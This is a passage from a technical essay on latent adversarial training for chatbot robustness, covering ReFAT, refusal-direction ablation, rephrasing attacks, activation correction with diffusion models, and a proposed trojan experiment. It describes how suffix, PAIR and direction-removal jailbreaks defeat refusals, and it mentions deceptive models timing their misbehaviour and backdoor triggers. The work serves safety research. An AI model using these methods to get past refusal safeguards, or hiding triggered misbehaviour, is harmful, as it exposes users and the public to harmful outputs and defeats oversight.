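Weighting states by how likely they are to occur in use would avoid a sharp cutoff. Hubinger suggested this in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, with an overseer built from the model itself estimating the probabilities. But the estimates require knowledge of the conditions in which the model will be used, and Hubinger worries that this knowledge could help a deceptive model choose when to misbehave.

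### Removing one direction found from real prompts

Refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT), the method that Yu and colleagues introduced, replaces the adversarial search with a fixed change to the activations. The change comes from the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests:

$$r=\frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{x\in D_{\text{harmful}}}f(x)\;-\;\frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{x\in D_{\text{harmless}}}f(x)$$

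Earlier research had found that removing this direction, called the refusal direction, often makes a chatbot comply with harmful requests. During training, ReFAT removes it from the activations of some harmful requests and teaches the model to refuse anyway:

$$h \leftarrow h-\hat r\,\hat r^{\top}h, \qquad \hat r=\frac{r}{\|r\|_2}$$

The model then has to recognise harmful requests by other features. Training changes the activations, so ReFAT recalculates the direction every four steps from small samples of harmful and harmless requests.

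Yu and colleagues chose the refusal direction because text attacks also seem to use it. They compared harmful requests before and after four successful kinds of attack, including optimised suffixes and PAIR. On average, each kind of attack moved the activations against this direction far more than chance would predict. When they restored the component along this direction to its usual value for harmful requests, the attacks mostly stopped working. This is good evidence that the direction matters, but increasing this component can make a model refuse requests in general, so restoring it might also block an attack that worked in another way.

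Mishra and colleagues seem to disagree. They gave a small model up to 64 examples of harmful requests being answered, which eventually made it comply. As the number of examples grew, its activations moved further from those produced by steering along the refusal direction. Both findings can be true if the examples also changed many other parts of the activations, because the total distance can grow even if the component along one direction becomes more similar. In that case, a perturbation that no real text produces could still be useful for LAT if it changes the same component as a real attack.

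The table shows attack success rates and MT-Bench scores for Llama-3-8B in tests by Yu and colleagues. "Refusal training" used the same data as ReFAT but did not remove the direction.

| Training | Optimised suffix | PAIR | Human-written jailbreaks | Removing the refusal direction | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 27.1% | 29.9% | 7.1% | 53.3% | 7.24 |
| Refusal training | 28.3% | 29.1% | 7.2% | 50.8% | 6.85 |
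| CAT | 11.8% | 16.1% | 8.0% | 36.5% | 6.94 |
| LAT | 9.1% | 20.7% | 6.3% | 45.0% | 6.54 |
| ReFAT | 13.3% | 11.5% | 5.5% | 10.4% | 6.98 |

ReFAT more than halved the success of PAIR and of optimised suffixes compared with refusal training, so removing the direction clearly helped. It also did better than LAT against PAIR, with far less computation, but worse against suffixes. The comparison with LAT is less controlled, because Yu and colleagues tested a LAT model released by Sheshadri and colleagues rather than one trained on the same data.

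ReFAT is only partly a manifold restriction. Real prompts determine the direction of the perturbation, but nothing ensures that the resulting activation is realistic. If harmful requests average 8 along the refusal direction and harmless ones average 3, ReFAT still sets the value to 0, which is typical of neither. Yu and colleagues had noticed this problem when they removed the direction from a finished model, and they avoided it by setting the value to the harmless average. They left this correction out of training because it took extra computation and made little difference. The results suggest that, for these attacks, a well-chosen direction can replace a wide search, but they don't show whether the perturbed activations need to be ones that real text can produce.

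ReFAT's failures are a small example of the main objection. Some suffixes still broke the model by making it answer in Italian or slang, which was quite different from the language and style of the harmless requests used to find the direction. Yu and colleagues recommend using more diverse requests, which should help with styles someone thinks to include. The evidence for these failures is a few examples rather than a measured failure rate.

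### How unrestricted LAT changes the refusal direction

If a wide search covered every important direction, we would expect a LAT model to stop depending on any one of them. Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) expected this but found the opposite in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*. They trained versions of Llama-2-7b-chat with LAT at the fourth layer and with embedding perturbations, then compared each model's activations on 100 pairs of harmful and harmless requests.

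In the LAT model, two directions accounted for about 75% of the variance in the differences between harmful and harmless requests, compared with about 54% in the original model and 49% in the model trained on perturbed embeddings. Removing each model's own refusal direction left the LAT model refusing 16.9% of harmful requests, the original model 20.4%, and the model trained on perturbed embeddings 38.1%.

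The confidence intervals for the LAT model and the original model overlap, so LAT may not have made the model more vulnerable. But it clearly didn't match the gain from perturbing embeddings. The refusal direction from the LAT model was also the most effective for attacking all three models.

This agrees with the 45.0% success rate against LAT in the table, although the models and versions of LAT differ. A likely explanation is that the norm budget allows small changes in every direction but none large enough to remove the refusal direction entirely. Abbas and colleagues did not test this explanation and studied only one model. Users cannot remove a direction from a chatbot's activations by typing, so the weakness matters for ordinary use only to the extent that text attacks suppress the same direction, as Yu and colleagues found they do.

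### Combining valid rephrasings

*REALISTA* (2026) offers a richer restriction, which has so far been used only to attack models. The attack searches for rephrasings of a question that make a language model hallucinate, or give a false or unreliable answer. For each question, it builds a set of editing directions, each corresponding to a fluent rephrasing with the same meaning. It then searches over continuous combinations of these directions in latent space.

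Combining the rephrasings allows a finer search than trying them one by one. *SECA*, a related attack, also searches for fluent prompts with the same meaning, on the grounds that nonsense tokens or changed questions reveal little about how hallucinations arise in practice. A restricted search can still be effective. *REALISTA* matched or beat earlier realistic attacks on open models, and it also worked on large reasoning models giving free-form answers, where earlier realistic attacks had failed.

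A training method could borrow the idea by combining differences between real activations:

$$\delta=\sum_{k}a_k\big(f(x_k)-f(x)\big),\qquad a_k\ge 0,\quad \sum_k a_k\le 1$$

Here $x_1, x_2, \dots$ are rephrasings of the request $x$, and the attack chooses the weights $a_k$. If one weight is 1 and the rest are 0, the perturbed activation is that of a real rephrasing, as long as the two prompts' tokens can be lined up. Other weights give mixtures that probably match no prompt. This version would largely solve the problem of changed labels, since a rephrased harmful request should still be refused.

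Nobody seems to have trained a chatbot this way. ASCC applies a similar restriction to text classifiers by searching mixtures of synonyms' embeddings, and it lowered clean accuracy on every dataset where Altinisik and colleagues tested it. *Same Question, Different Words* (2025) uses latent perturbations in training to make models less sensitive to rewording, but that goal alone does not limit the perturbations to valid rephrasings. Searching only mixtures of ordinary rephrasings is also unlikely to find failures that depend on a secret phrase or an unfamiliar topic.

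### Pulling activations back with a generative model

A generative model of activations comes closest to the restriction used for images. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, trained diffusion models on a billion activations that Llama models produced while processing web text. They call the result a generative latent prior. To move an altered activation back towards real ones, they:

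1. Mix the activation with an equal weight of random noise, after putting both on the same scale.
2. Run the diffusion model for 20 steps to remove the noise, which yields an activation more like those in its training data.
3. Put the result back into the language model in place of the altered activation.

The noise hides fine details, which the diffusion model fills in with typical ones. More noise gives a stronger correction but preserves less of the original change.

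Luo and colleagues used the method for steering. Strong steering tends to make a language model's output repetitive or incoherent, and the correction made the text more fluent for the same strength of the intended effect. They could also push an 8-billion-parameter Llama chatbot further towards an "evil" persona without losing fluency. The bad behaviour therefore persisted when the correction moved activations towards typical ones, so LAT might still find failures if its perturbations were restricted in this way. But fluent output does not prove that any prompt produces the corrected activations.

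The diffusion model's samples looked much like real activations when plotted along the two directions of greatest variance, but a stricter statistical comparison found a difference. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, generated activations were 5.93 from real ones, while two sets of real activations were 2.60 apart. The diffusion model also handles each token's activation separately. Mishra and colleagues proved that even if steering makes the activation at one token match some other prompt's, the next token's activation will almost certainly not match. A sequence of activations can therefore look realistic at every token even though no text could produce the whole sequence.

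The correction would also tend to erase rare triggers. Suppose a feature is normally distributed in ordinary text, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a trigger sets it to 5. A diffusion model that had learned this distribution perfectly would pull the 5 back to about 3.5 on average. If the failure occurs only above 4, the correction would usually prevent it before LAT could train against it. Training the diffusion model on more varied text would help only if that text contained the trigger.

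Luo and colleagues did not use their model in adversarial training, which would take a lot of computation. Their model for the larger Llama has 3.4 billion parameters, so running it for 20 steps takes roughly as much computation as eight passes through the Llama. Correcting the activations after each of 16 attack steps would add well over 100 passes to each training example, though this is still far below the more than 2,500 that R2D2 needs.

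### An experiment that would decide the question

No published experiment seems to compare restricted and unrestricted latent perturbations under equal conditions. Casper and colleagues left ways of restricting latent attacks to future work. A fair test would start from copies of one chatbot and perturb the same middle layer in each. It would freeze all the earlier layers, so that the reachable activations stayed the same throughout training. The copies would differ only in their perturbations:

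- **Unrestricted:** PGD within a norm ball.
- **Restricted:** the same search, with a generative model correcting the activations after each step.
- **Mixed:** unrestricted perturbations in half of the batches and restricted ones in the other half.
- **Shortened:** unrestricted perturbations scaled down to the length of the restricted ones.
- **None:** the same training data without perturbations.

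The shortened perturbations are needed because the correction may change a perturbation's size as well as its direction. Without them, a gain in helpfulness might come only from a weaker attack. The other methods should also get extra computation, for example as more attack steps, to match what the restricted method uses for its generative model. Another mixed design could start with tight limits on the adversary and loosen them as the model becomes more robust, as *Latent Adversarial Training* suggests.

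The tests should include optimised suffixes, jailbreaks written by people, and harmful requests in the past tense and in other languages. They should also include harmless requests, scored for both refusals and answer quality. Researchers would choose the budgets and stopping points using a separate set of failures, and compare the models at the same rate of compliance with harmless requests. To reliably detect a fall in attack success from 20% to 10%, they would need about 200 requests per model, several times the 40 used to test MixAT.

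Planted trojans would test the main objection. Some triggers should be phrases that occur in the text used to fit the generative model, and others should be absent from it. The objection would be right if training with restricted perturbations removed only the trojans whose triggers occur in that text, while training with unrestricted perturbations removed both kinds. If restricted training also removed both kinds, typical activations would be a better guide to unforeseen failures than the objection suggests.

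The researchers would know the triggers, so they could also check the containment argument. For each prompt that caused a failure, they could measure whether its activations lay inside the norm balls used in training, and how much the generative model's correction changed those activations. If most failures lay outside the balls, a wider or better-aimed search would be worth trying. If most lay inside, the problem would be in the attack or the training, and changing the restriction would not fix it.
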